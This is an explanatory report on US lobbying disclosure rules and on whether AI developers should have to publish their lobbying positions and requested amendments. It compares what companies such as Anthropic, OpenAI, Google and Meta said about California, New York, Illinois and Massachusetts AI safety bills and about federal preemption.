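# Requiring AI Developers to Disclose Their Lobbying Positions and Requests

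## What lobbying disclosure is, and what a position or a request adds

Lobbying is the attempt to influence legislators and other officials, usually by talking or writing to them. Companies, trade associations, unions and charities pay specialists to do it. Lobbying disclosure laws require these lobbyists, or the clients who pay them, to file reports in an official public database called the lobbying register. The reports usually name the lobbyist and the client, and often the subject. Many leave out the position the lobbyist took on a bill (for or against) and the request (the change in wording the client wanted). Companies that develop the most capable AI models now lobby on laws about the safety of those models, and the question is whether they should have to disclose their positions and requests.

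### Who files reports, and why

Countries define lobbying differently. The US federal definitions matter most for AI developers because the largest Western ones are American. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time working for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a senior official or to a member or employee of Congress about matters such as legislation, regulation or federal policy. Research and planning for such contacts count towards the 20 percent.

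The duty to register falls on organisations. A lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. A company that employs its own lobbyists registers as its own client once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A large AI developer therefore typically appears in the register several times, once in its own name and once for each outside firm it hires.

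Some communications are excluded from the definition of a lobbying contact because the public can already read them. The House Judiciary Committee explained in *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* (1995), its report on the bill that became the present law, that testimony to a congressional committee and written comments filed in a public proceeding are not lobbying contacts. Lobbying disclosure reports mainly concern conversations and papers that leave no other public record.

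According to the U.S. Senate's text of the *Lobbying Disclosure Act*, Congress found that representative government requires public awareness of what paid lobbyists do, and that effective disclosure will increase public confidence in the integrity of government. The Judiciary Committee also cited the constitutional right to petition the government, which a disclosure law must leave intact.

Congress first required paid lobbyists to register in 1946. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 repealed that law and set detailed reporting thresholds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. Amendments in 2007 replaced twice-yearly reports with quarterly ones and required a searchable online database.

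### Five levels of detail

A legislature writing a lobbying disclosure rule has to decide how much detail to require. The five main levels are who lobbied, how much they spent, which topic or bill they lobbied on, which side they took, and what exact change they sought.

Suppose an AI safety bill, Bill 210, contains this clause: "A developer shall report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it." A developer, Company A, lobbies on the bill.

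| Level of detail | Entry in the register | What a reader learns about the 72-hour clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who lobbied | Company A, two lobbyists | Nothing yet. Company A wants something from the legislature. |
| How much | $400,000 this quarter | Still nothing, though the company evidently cares about something. |
| Which topic or bill | Bill 210, AI safety | Company A has an interest in the bill that contains the clause. It may be a friend or an enemy of it. |
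| Which side | Support, with proposed amendments | Company A would accept the bill in some altered form. The clause may or may not be the part it wants to alter. |
| What exact change | Replace "72 hours" with "30 days"; start the clock when the company confirms the incident | Company A wants a much slower duty, and wants control over when the clock starts. |

News coverage of AI lobbying often stays at the second level because spending is easy to report and compare. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the previous quarter (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project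 On Government Oversight, reasonably links a third-quarter spike to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. But spending totals don't show whether a company lobbied to pass a safety bill or to defeat it.

Registers do not always add these levels in the order of the table. The *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, counts 29 countries with a working register. All 29 require the name of the lobbyist or organisation, but only 12 require the specific law or regulation targeted, and 7 require budgets or expenses. The survey's criteria do not cover which side a lobbyist took, so it gives no figure for the fourth level.

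The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), which is not legally binding, goes further than the organisation's survey. Member governments agreed that the public should be able to find out online who is lobbying whom, on what policy or legal act, with what objectives, and with what supporting documents. "Objectives" covers roughly the fourth and fifth levels, and the documents would often contain the fifth in the lobbyist's own words. Under the Recommendation, governments should also consider exemptions for confidential and market-sensitive information, which a company's papers on its unreleased models might well contain.

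### A position is a label, a request is a text

The fourth level is the organisation's position, and the fifth is its request. Position disclosure requires the organisation to report its position. Request disclosure requires it to report what it asked an official for, or to publish the documents it gave the official.

Lobbyists can report a position by choosing from a drop-down menu. New York lobbyists already report the numbers of the bills they work on, and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9557B* (2026) would make them report their positions too. The civic group Reinvent Albany lists the bill's four labels in its *Memo of Support* (2026): in support, in support with proposed amendments, in opposition, and in opposition with proposed amendments. Colorado already has a similar menu, with an extra option for clients who are only monitoring a bill, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other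 States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). These labels take moments to file, and anyone can count them across hundreds of organisations.

These labels don't show what changes a company wants. If a second developer, Company B, also files "support, with proposed amendments" on Bill 210 but wants the deadline cut from 72 hours to 24, the two companies will appear to agree in the register, even though they want opposite changes to the one clause that concerns them both. The labels can also exaggerate a conflict, because a company that files "in opposition with proposed amendments" may object only to a single definition.

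A lobbyist can also make a request before any bill exists, for example by giving a legislator's staff a complete draft and hoping that someone introduces it. In October 2026, a leak exposed an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive. A rule limited to positions on numbered bills would not have covered that draft.

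### The developers and the laws at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok.

Safety legislation aims to prevent AI models from causing severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by acting on their own in ways their developers never intended. It usually requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for managing the risks, submit to audits and report serious incidents to a public authority. Some bills add legal liability for damage. Developers have also made their own proposals. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* would require a public framework for assessing and reducing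 severe risks, and suggests limiting this duty to companies above a threshold such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. OpenAI likewise wants the requirements to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. A policy researcher interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* said one bill in Congress would standardise the safety frameworks and model documentation that companies such as OpenAI and Google already publish voluntarily.

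Much of the argument is therefore about thresholds, deadlines and definitions. Two companies can both favour "AI safety legislation" and disagree on all three, so a company's position leaves out more of what it is requesting than it would on a bill that simply bans or permits something.

### The case for disclosure, and the main doubt

Reinvent Albany argues for disclosing positions by pointing to New York, where organisations spent a record $377 million on lobbying in 2024 and the public has no way to tell how much of it went to support bills and how much to oppose them.

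The argument is stronger for AI developers because they talk about regulation so much. In September 2026, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that technology executives were asking for rules while President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to write them. OpenAI says it expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". A voter who wants to know whether it did would have to piece the answer together from the letters and statements the company chose to publish. With position disclosure, the voter could look up the company's position on each bill.

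A legislator who hears that a company welcomes a bill could also check whether the company had filed in opposition, and see who else had taken a side. Some investors rely on a company's published safety commitments to judge its legal and commercial risks, so it matters to them if the company lobbies against a law that would make those commitments binding. The OECD's recommendation includes the related principle that governments should ensure companies' lobbying is consistent with their commitments on responsible business conduct.

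None of this assumes that the developers say one thing and lobby for another. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a blog post that collects their public stances, reports its writer's impression that the companies oppose regulation even more in private than in public. The post offers no evidence for this impression, so it should carry little weight. A record of positions would help test it, and a company that had supported safety bills all along could cite the record as evidence.

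The main doubt is that companies could comply with such a rule and reveal very little. In the United States, the 1946 law required lobbyists to state whether they were for or against each bill. In 1995 the House Judiciary Committee noted that the GAO, Congress's audit agency, had reviewed more than a thousand reports filed in 1989 and found that only 32 percent gave the titles and numbers of bills as the law required. A lobbyist who does not identify the bill cannot usefully state a side on it. Some filers described their interests so broadly that, in the committee's words, the descriptions "reveal virtually nothing". The committee's summary of what the new reports would contain does not include the side taken.

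It is less clear how much this should worry a legislator today. Under the 1946 law, nobody checked the filings for accuracy, lobbyists had little guidance on what to write, and the only penalties were criminal ones that prosecutors rarely sought. Filers now do better on the items they must report. GAO's latest audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of quarterly reports. But an amount of money is easier to verify than a position. Opponents of the New York bill argue that support and opposition are too complicated to report and that the state could not enforce the rule. Reinvent Albany answers that Montana, Colorado, Wisconsin and Nebraska already require such reporting.

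That answer addresses the objection about feasibility better than the one about evasion. Company A could truthfully file "support, with proposed amendments" even if its amendments would make the 72-hour clause ineffective. Request disclosure would reveal this if the rule required companies to disclose their proposed wording. If a summary were enough, a company might comply by writing "discussed incident-reporting provisions". Requiring companies to publish documents leaves less room for vagueness but gives lobbyists a reason to make their requests by phone.

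### Advice from industry

A published request is not evidence of wrongdoing. Both OECD documents treat lobbying as a legitimate part of making policy, and the 2026 outlook says it can contribute expertise that leads to better and more proportionate rules. For example, Company A's engineers may know that it often takes a week to tell a serious incident from a faulty log file, and that a 72-hour deadline would overwhelm the state with false alarms. If so, starting the 72 hours later would improve the law, and the legislature could hardly have learned this from anyone outside the industry.

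Regulatory capture is industry influence that leads policy to serve private interests against the public interest. It depends on the outcome, so a company's request is not enough to establish it. Self-interest can also lead a company to support a rule as well as oppose one. The OECD warns that special interests may get governments to abandon necessary regulation, and that governments may also adopt excessive regulation that protects established firms from competitors. A large developer might support a costly audit duty partly because smaller rivals could not afford it, and the register would list its position only as "in support". If the proposed text were public, a rival, an academic or an official who had handled such incidents could say whether 30 days was reasonable, ideally before the vote.

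## What AI developers have said on the record about safety bills

Several frontier developers have sent lawmakers letters requesting changes to safety bills, and one asked California to relax a 72-hour reporting deadline. Journalists and the companies have published some of these letters. Organisations can also register a position on a bill with California's legislature, whose staff list the positions in their bill analyses. When both documents are available, readers can compare the position a company registered with the changes it requested.

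### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, according to the June 2024 text printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written plan for managing such risks, called a safety and security protocol. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists the other main duties as a shutdown mechanism, risk assessments and outside audits.

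Google registered as "oppose unless amended". It told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) that Google also argued that testing duties and state oversight could fragment regulation, and that it wanted California to align with federal efforts.

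Meta's five-page letter to Wiener was hostile, although the company registered only "concerns" about the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive's complaint that the bill would hold developers to "standards that don't exist" and ask too much of open-source providers, companies that let anyone download and modify their models. A count of opponents based only on registered positions would include Google but miss Meta.

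OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener about SB 1047 on 21 August, with "OPPOSE" in the subject line. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate it because it affects national security and American competitiveness. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported and proposed no amendments to SB 1047. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to state agencies policing biological and nuclear risks, because he thought the federal government should do it.

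According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has also argued that third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation, but Kwon mentions neither in the letter. OpenAI may have made that argument elsewhere. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, and OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California lawmakers' AI bills could set a new code of conduct*. Kwon doesn't say in the letter what the company asked for during those months.

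Elon Musk backed the bill in a post on X. Trackers usually list this as xAI's position, though a chief executive's post is weaker evidence than a letter from the company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He accepted that the problem was urgent but said any framework had to rest on empirical evidence and adapt as the technology changed.

### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

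Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July under the heading "SUPPORT IF AMENDED". The company stated that it did not support the bill in its current form, though a reader who saw only the heading might think it did. It promised support if lawmakers made all of its changes, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

Anthropic wanted large changes. It wanted developers to publish a safety plan but did not want the state to decide what the plan contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to produce or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice and the shortfall had materially contributed to the harm.

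In mid-August the committee passed an amended bill. In Anthropic's second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, chief executive Dario Amodei described it as halfway between the original bill and the company's own version (Anthropic, 2024).

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What Anthropic reported in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Lawmakers abolished it but gave some of its powers to another agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors |
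| Restrict enforcement before any harm occurs | Much narrower, though the attorney general could still seek court orders before harm |
| Let the quality of a company's safety plan affect its liability | In the bill |
| Report safety incidents within 15 days instead of 72 hours | Not addressed |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not addressed |
| Drop the identity checks that cloud companies must run on large customers | Not addressed |

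People can reasonably disagree about whether the July proposals would have weakened the bill, though both sides would need to see the proposed changes to debate this. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed rules, and that a state agency might enforce the wrong measures as a result. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product launch. A critic could answer that liability comes too late for the victims of a catastrophe, and that it is a weak deterrent if the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

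Anthropic said a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident, so it favored a longer one. A short first notice with details to follow might meet that concern.

Anthropic's August letter is harder to label. Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. He put no position in the subject line and did not ask Newsom to sign. The Future of Life Institute calls this cautious support, while other observers count Anthropic as neutral. None of the four labels in New York's pending disclosure bill would have fit the letter well.

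The letters also show that Meta and Anthropic disagreed about liability. Meta objected that developers could be, in Government Technology's words, "on the hook" for how someone else used their technology. Anthropic proposed that developers should share liability in some such cases, arguing that they can train an AI model to refuse harmful uses. The terms "concerns" and "support if amended" don't show this disagreement.

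### California's SB 53

In 2025 Wiener tried again with SB 53, a narrower bill based on a report by a working group that Newsom convened after his veto. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

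Lawmakers weakened the bill considerably on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that they did so to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In its summary, the committee does not identify which organisation asked for which change.

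SB 53's 15-day deadline and its exclusion of contractors match requests that Anthropic had made unsuccessfully on SB 1047. This does not show that Anthropic's requests led to them, because the working group had reported in the meantime and trade associations had pressed their own objections. In September 2025, three of these associations still objected that 15 days was too inflexible because a company might not have all the facts by then. They also wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

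Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support. It told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety disclosures. Those reasons are consistent with both a sincere concern for safety and the self-interest of a company that expected to spend little on complying.

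Even the official lists of positions were inconsistent. The Senate analysts' list of supporters, verified on 9 September, omitted Anthropic, which had just endorsed the bill. The Assembly committee included it two days later. The committee listed two trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as "oppose unless amended", while the Senate's analysts listed both as simply opposed. The committee also warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

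OpenAI's position is disputed. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to have California treat a developer as complying with its requirements if the developer had signed a similar framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal testing centre. On its face, the request would have let the company meet California's requirements through commitments it had made elsewhere.

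Lehane never mentioned SB 53, so the Future of Life Institute recorded "no public stance" for OpenAI, though some observers read his letter as opposition to the bill. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* counts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the opponents of California's efforts, and reports that the company subpoenaed a lawyer who had worked on SB 53, seeking his documents about the bill. A rule limited to numbered bills might not cover Lehane's letter or Anthropic's leaked draft, even though the letter contains a clearer request than OpenAI's formal opposition to SB 1047.

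The amended bill includes a more limited version of the same idea. It lets California's emergency services office accept federal laws, regulations or guidance, but not the European code, in place of the state's requirements, provided the federal standards are at least as strict.

Google and Meta took no formal position of their own on the bill. The newsletter Project Liberty reports that Wiener wrote to both companies and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their views, and that most of the industry stayed publicly neutral. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement. Any replies to Wiener would be better evidence of what the companies wanted before the vote.

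### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks and incident reports, but it gave developers only 72 hours to report incidents and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Trade associations with ties to Google and Meta opposed it. The Future of Life Institute found no position on it from OpenAI or xAI. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, publicly criticised the bill, although Anthropic supported SB 53.

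New York has since enacted and amended the law. Developers still have 72 hours to report an incident, but the maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine fell to California's level, but the deadline is still much shorter than California's. The developers' public positions don't explain this outcome, since the companies that objected most clearly did so through associations.

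Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit to check whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the mandated disclosures.

Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that OpenAI now wants other states to copy Illinois. This is a substantial change from 2024, when Kwon insisted that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level. The change may reflect a new view of audits. It may also be a practical choice by a company that expects states to legislate anyway and prefers an existing law to a stricter one. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI made the case for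 Illinois while arguing against a tougher proposal in Massachusetts, but that doesn't rule out the first.

### The Massachusetts proposal

The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the Massachusetts Senate passed the package on 24 July 2026 with AI regulations attached. The regulations would have independent reviewers assess the leading developers' models for catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days, looking for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or to cause $1 billion of property damage. The public could read the findings, but the state could not use them to halt development.

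Illinois auditors check whether a company is following its own plan, while the Massachusetts reviewers would assess whether the model is dangerous, whatever the plan says. A company that follows a weak plan could therefore pass the Illinois audit, and the Massachusetts review might still find a serious risk.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI warned that repeated reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers feared. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The strength of this objection depends on how long a review takes and whether a company would wait for it before releasing a model. The state could not block a release because of the findings, so any delay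 would have to come from the review itself or from the company's response to the findings.

In letters to lawmakers in August, OpenAI proposed annual audits following Illinois's approach and complained of "fragmented oversight". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, a second-hand account of the dispute, also lists Google as an opponent but doesn't give Google's reasons.

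The proposal was still pending in early December 2026. The House had approved its own version of the package, without the AI rules, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators from both chambers were trying to agree on a common text, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Unfinished bills lapse when the session ends on 5 January 2027. If the negotiators drop the AI rules to save the rest of the package, the final vote will not show whether the companies' objections persuaded them.

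### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, would settle many of these disputes at once. In 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws after governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers objected. President Trump called for a single federal standard that November. An attempt to add preemption to a defence bill failed, and in December Trump issued an executive order to pursue a national standard. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Washington Legal Foundation's blog described it as the latest attempt at preemption (WLF 2026).

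In 2025, OpenAI and Meta supported federal preemption of state AI rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. OpenAI argued that one national framework would better promote innovation, and Meta warned that companies would struggle to comply with many different laws. Google called for federal leadership and cautioned that state rules could hinder innovation. xAI took no public stance.

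Anthropic opposed the 2025 efforts to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, and Amodei argued that states should keep the authority to set safety and transparency standards. A few months later, in endorsing SB 53, Anthropic wrote that frontier AI safety was "best addressed at the federal level", which the Future of Life Institute treated as a departure from its earlier stance. But Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that federal rules might be best in theory but Congress was unlikely to act in time. Preferring a federal safety law is consistent with opposing a moratorium that put nothing in place of the state laws.

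One company that supports preemption might accept a federal law as strict as Illinois's, while another might want Congress to cancel the state laws without replacing them, so "supports preemption" is a poor description of what a company wants. Supporters of the 2026 draft presented it as a national version of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The advertising watchdog Check My Ads welcomed its proposals on audits and enforcement by state attorneys general, but objected that it would eliminate state authority without requiring any company to make its product safe. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have overridden some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that wording, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

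### The positions side by side

In the table, "letter" means the position comes from a company's own letter, including letters quoted by journalists or legislative staff. "Report" means it comes from a press account, a research group or a public remark. "No record" means none of these documents contains the company's own position.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts proposal | Federal preemption |
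|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then benefits "likely outweigh" costs (letter) | Support (letter) | Policy lead critical of the 2025 text (report) | No record | Support (report) | Against the 2025 efforts, but prefers federal rules (report) |
| Google | Oppose unless amended (letter) | No record | No record | No record | Oppose (report) | Wants federal leadership (report) |
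| Meta | Concerns (letter) | Qualified praise after passage (report) | No record | No record | No record | Support (report) |
| OpenAI | Oppose (letter) | Disputed; asked for other frameworks to count as compliance (letter) | No record | Favours it as a model for other states (report) | Oppose (report) | Support (report) |
| xAI | Musk in favour (report) | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record |

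The evidence is best for SB 1047, because four of the five companies wrote letters about it that became public. The evidence for the Massachusetts proposal, which would impose heavier testing requirements than any enacted state law, consists of press accounts. An empty cell is difficult to interpret because a company may have ignored the bill, left the lobbying to a trade association, or lobbied privately. Position disclosure would distinguish companies that ignored the bill from those that lobbied privately. To identify companies that relied on a trade association, readers would also need to know which companies directed the association's lobbying.

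## What a US federal lobbying report shows and leaves out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all file quarterly reports on their federal lobbying, on a form called the LD-2. These reports list the lobbyists, the client, the subjects of the lobbying and the amount of money involved. Filers do not have to give their position on a bill, the change they asked for or the name of any official they met.

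### Who has to register

A company's duty to register depends on what its individual employees do. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their time for the client on lobbying. Because these tests apply to each person separately, a firm can lobby without having to register. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not register, even if the client pays it more than the registration threshold.

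Large AI developers employ people who lobby for much of their working week, and one such person is enough to require registration. A developer could in principle avoid this by spreading its meetings across executives, researchers and policy staff so that nobody spent 20 percent of their time lobbying. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) explains that the tests of contacts and time usually decide who registers, while the money thresholds matter mainly to organisations that lobby very little. The money thresholds will stay the same until January 2029, according to the U.S. House Clerk's *Notices and Announcements*.

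The employer must register within 45 days of hiring someone to make more than one lobbying contact or of that person's second contact, whichever comes first. It must then file a report, the LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter, even if it did no lobbying. A conversation on 1 July 2026 did not have to be reported until 20 October, by which time a committee could have rewritten the bill.

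Whether a contact counts also depends on the official's job. In the executive branch, the Act covers only contacts with the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the heads and other top officials of departments and agencies, generals and admirals, and a class of political appointees known as Schedule C. It generally leaves out career civil servants, even senior ones. For example, telling a White House adviser that a proposed test for biological weapons risk is too strict is a lobbying contact for an AI developer, but making the same complaint to a career scientist at a federal testing centre normally isn't, although the scientist may have more say over the test.

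### What filers enter

| Part of the LD-2 | What the filer enters | What the filer can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000 | The amount spent on each subject or bill |
| General subject | A standard category, such as environment or trade | |
| Specific issues | A description, with bill numbers where there are any | The position and the request |
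| Institutions contacted | The Senate, the House or named agencies | The officials, the dates and the number of meetings |
| Lobbyists | Employees who lobbied on the subject, with earlier government posts the first time they appear | Executives and others who lobbied but fall below the 20 percent test |
| Foreign interests | A foreign owner's or backer's interest in the issue | |

A position would most naturally go in the specific issues field. The Act's text, as published by FindLaw, requires bill numbers there "to the maximum extent practicable". The Secretary and Clerk add that a bill number alone is inadequate, because a bill can be long and the client may care about only one provision. They think a member of the public should be able to understand the issue just from reading the report.

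Filers are not expected to say whether they support or oppose the provisions they list. One model entry in the filing guidance, for a client interested in military clean-up funds, cites a defence spending bill and "all provisions relating to environmental restoration". A reader can find the right part of the bill but cannot tell whether the client wanted more money or less. Similarly, if one company wanted a hypothetical Bill 210 to allow 30 days for reporting an incident and another wanted 24 hours, both could correctly write "Bill 210, provisions on incident-reporting deadlines".

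The foreign interests field is an odd exception. In its model entry, a foreign company exports a product to the United States and "would benefit from [specific desired outcome]". Officials therefore already suggest that filers state an outcome, at least when a foreign entity has an interest in the issue. The same sentence could very likely fit on the form for an American AI developer.

The lobbyists field can omit the most influential person who lobbied for a company. In another of the official examples, the chief executive of a defence contractor flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The company includes his plane ticket and part of his salary in its total, but does not list him, because he spends less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying. The head of an AI company who stayed below that threshold could also spend a day lobbying senators without being listed.

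A company that files its own reports must include in its total the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. The association must identify any member that contributes more than $5,000 to its lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. Paying dues and attending the annual meeting do not count as taking an active part. An association that lists its members online can usually give the web address instead, unless a member has substantial control over the lobbying. A reader may therefore learn that a developer belongs to an association that lobbied on a safety bill, but not whether the developer was involved in the lobbying.

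### How officials check the reports

The Secretary and Clerk review filings and ask for corrections, but their guidance is not binding and they cannot enforce the law. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces it. A filer who knowingly fails to fix a defect within 60 days of notice risks a civil fine of up to $200,000, and one who breaks the law "knowingly and corruptly" risks up to five years in prison.

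GAO reviews compliance every year. Its 2026 audit found that 22 percent of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed their relevant earlier federal jobs. It also counted 12,391 failures to file that Congress referred to the Justice Department between 2016 and 2025. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) found that 97 percent of new registrants filed. These audits start from people who have already registered, and Roll Call's *GAO Report on Lobbying* (2014) pointed out that they reveal nothing about those who never did.

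The Act has no special record-keeping rules, and the Secretary and Clerk only recommend that filers keep supporting documents for six years. If Congress added a position field, GAO would need letters, emails or meeting notes to check the entries against, and lobbyists might not have kept those records.

### Three filings

Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* examines a report on Microsoft's lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2024. The report lists a $60,000 payment to West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm since renamed S3 Group. The figure is rounded, so the true amount could be anywhere between about $55,000 and $65,000. The report also names three lobbyists, whose LinkedIn profiles show that all are trained lawyers and that one had spent five years at the Justice Department. One had worked for the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and one had spent eight years with the Republican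 Senate leader Mitch McConnell, so Microsoft had evidently bought access to both parties.

It is much harder to work out what the lobbyists discussed. A single entry covers AI and other emerging technologies, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Elsewhere the report lists antitrust policy and two patent bills. It identifies the patent bills by name and number, but the entry covering AI doesn't identify any bills. Hillier notes that a reader cannot tell which issues the lobbyists prioritised, which they mentioned only in passing, or whom they spoke to.

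Hillier tried to correct for this by combining many reports, but the same terms appear in filings on different issues. A search for "safety" finds lobbying on protecting children online as well as lobbying on dangerous AI. Before mid-2025, nearly all the filings that mentioned federal preemption of state law concerned banks and other financial institutions.

Some filings are much more specific. One republished by the news organisation ProPublica cites S.2691, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, and "all provisions related to implementing disclosures to mitigate risks". The same client lobbied on "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". This level of detail is close to what the official guidance asks for. But the entry describes the subject of the provisions, so a client that wanted to remove the disclosures could have used the same words, even though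 they sound friendly to regulation.

The leading AI developers also describe their interests broadly. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and disclosed that it lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's lobbyists worked on AI transparency, among other things. Meta might have asked Congress for a strong transparency law, a weak one that overrode state laws, or none at all.

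### What the money can and cannot tell us

Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their lobbying spending, though older companies still spend more. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million.

| Federal lobbying | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
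|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta's lobbying spending barely changed in the third quarter, while OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so. POGO calculates that this was 61 percent more than a year earlier and 23 percent more than in the previous quarter.

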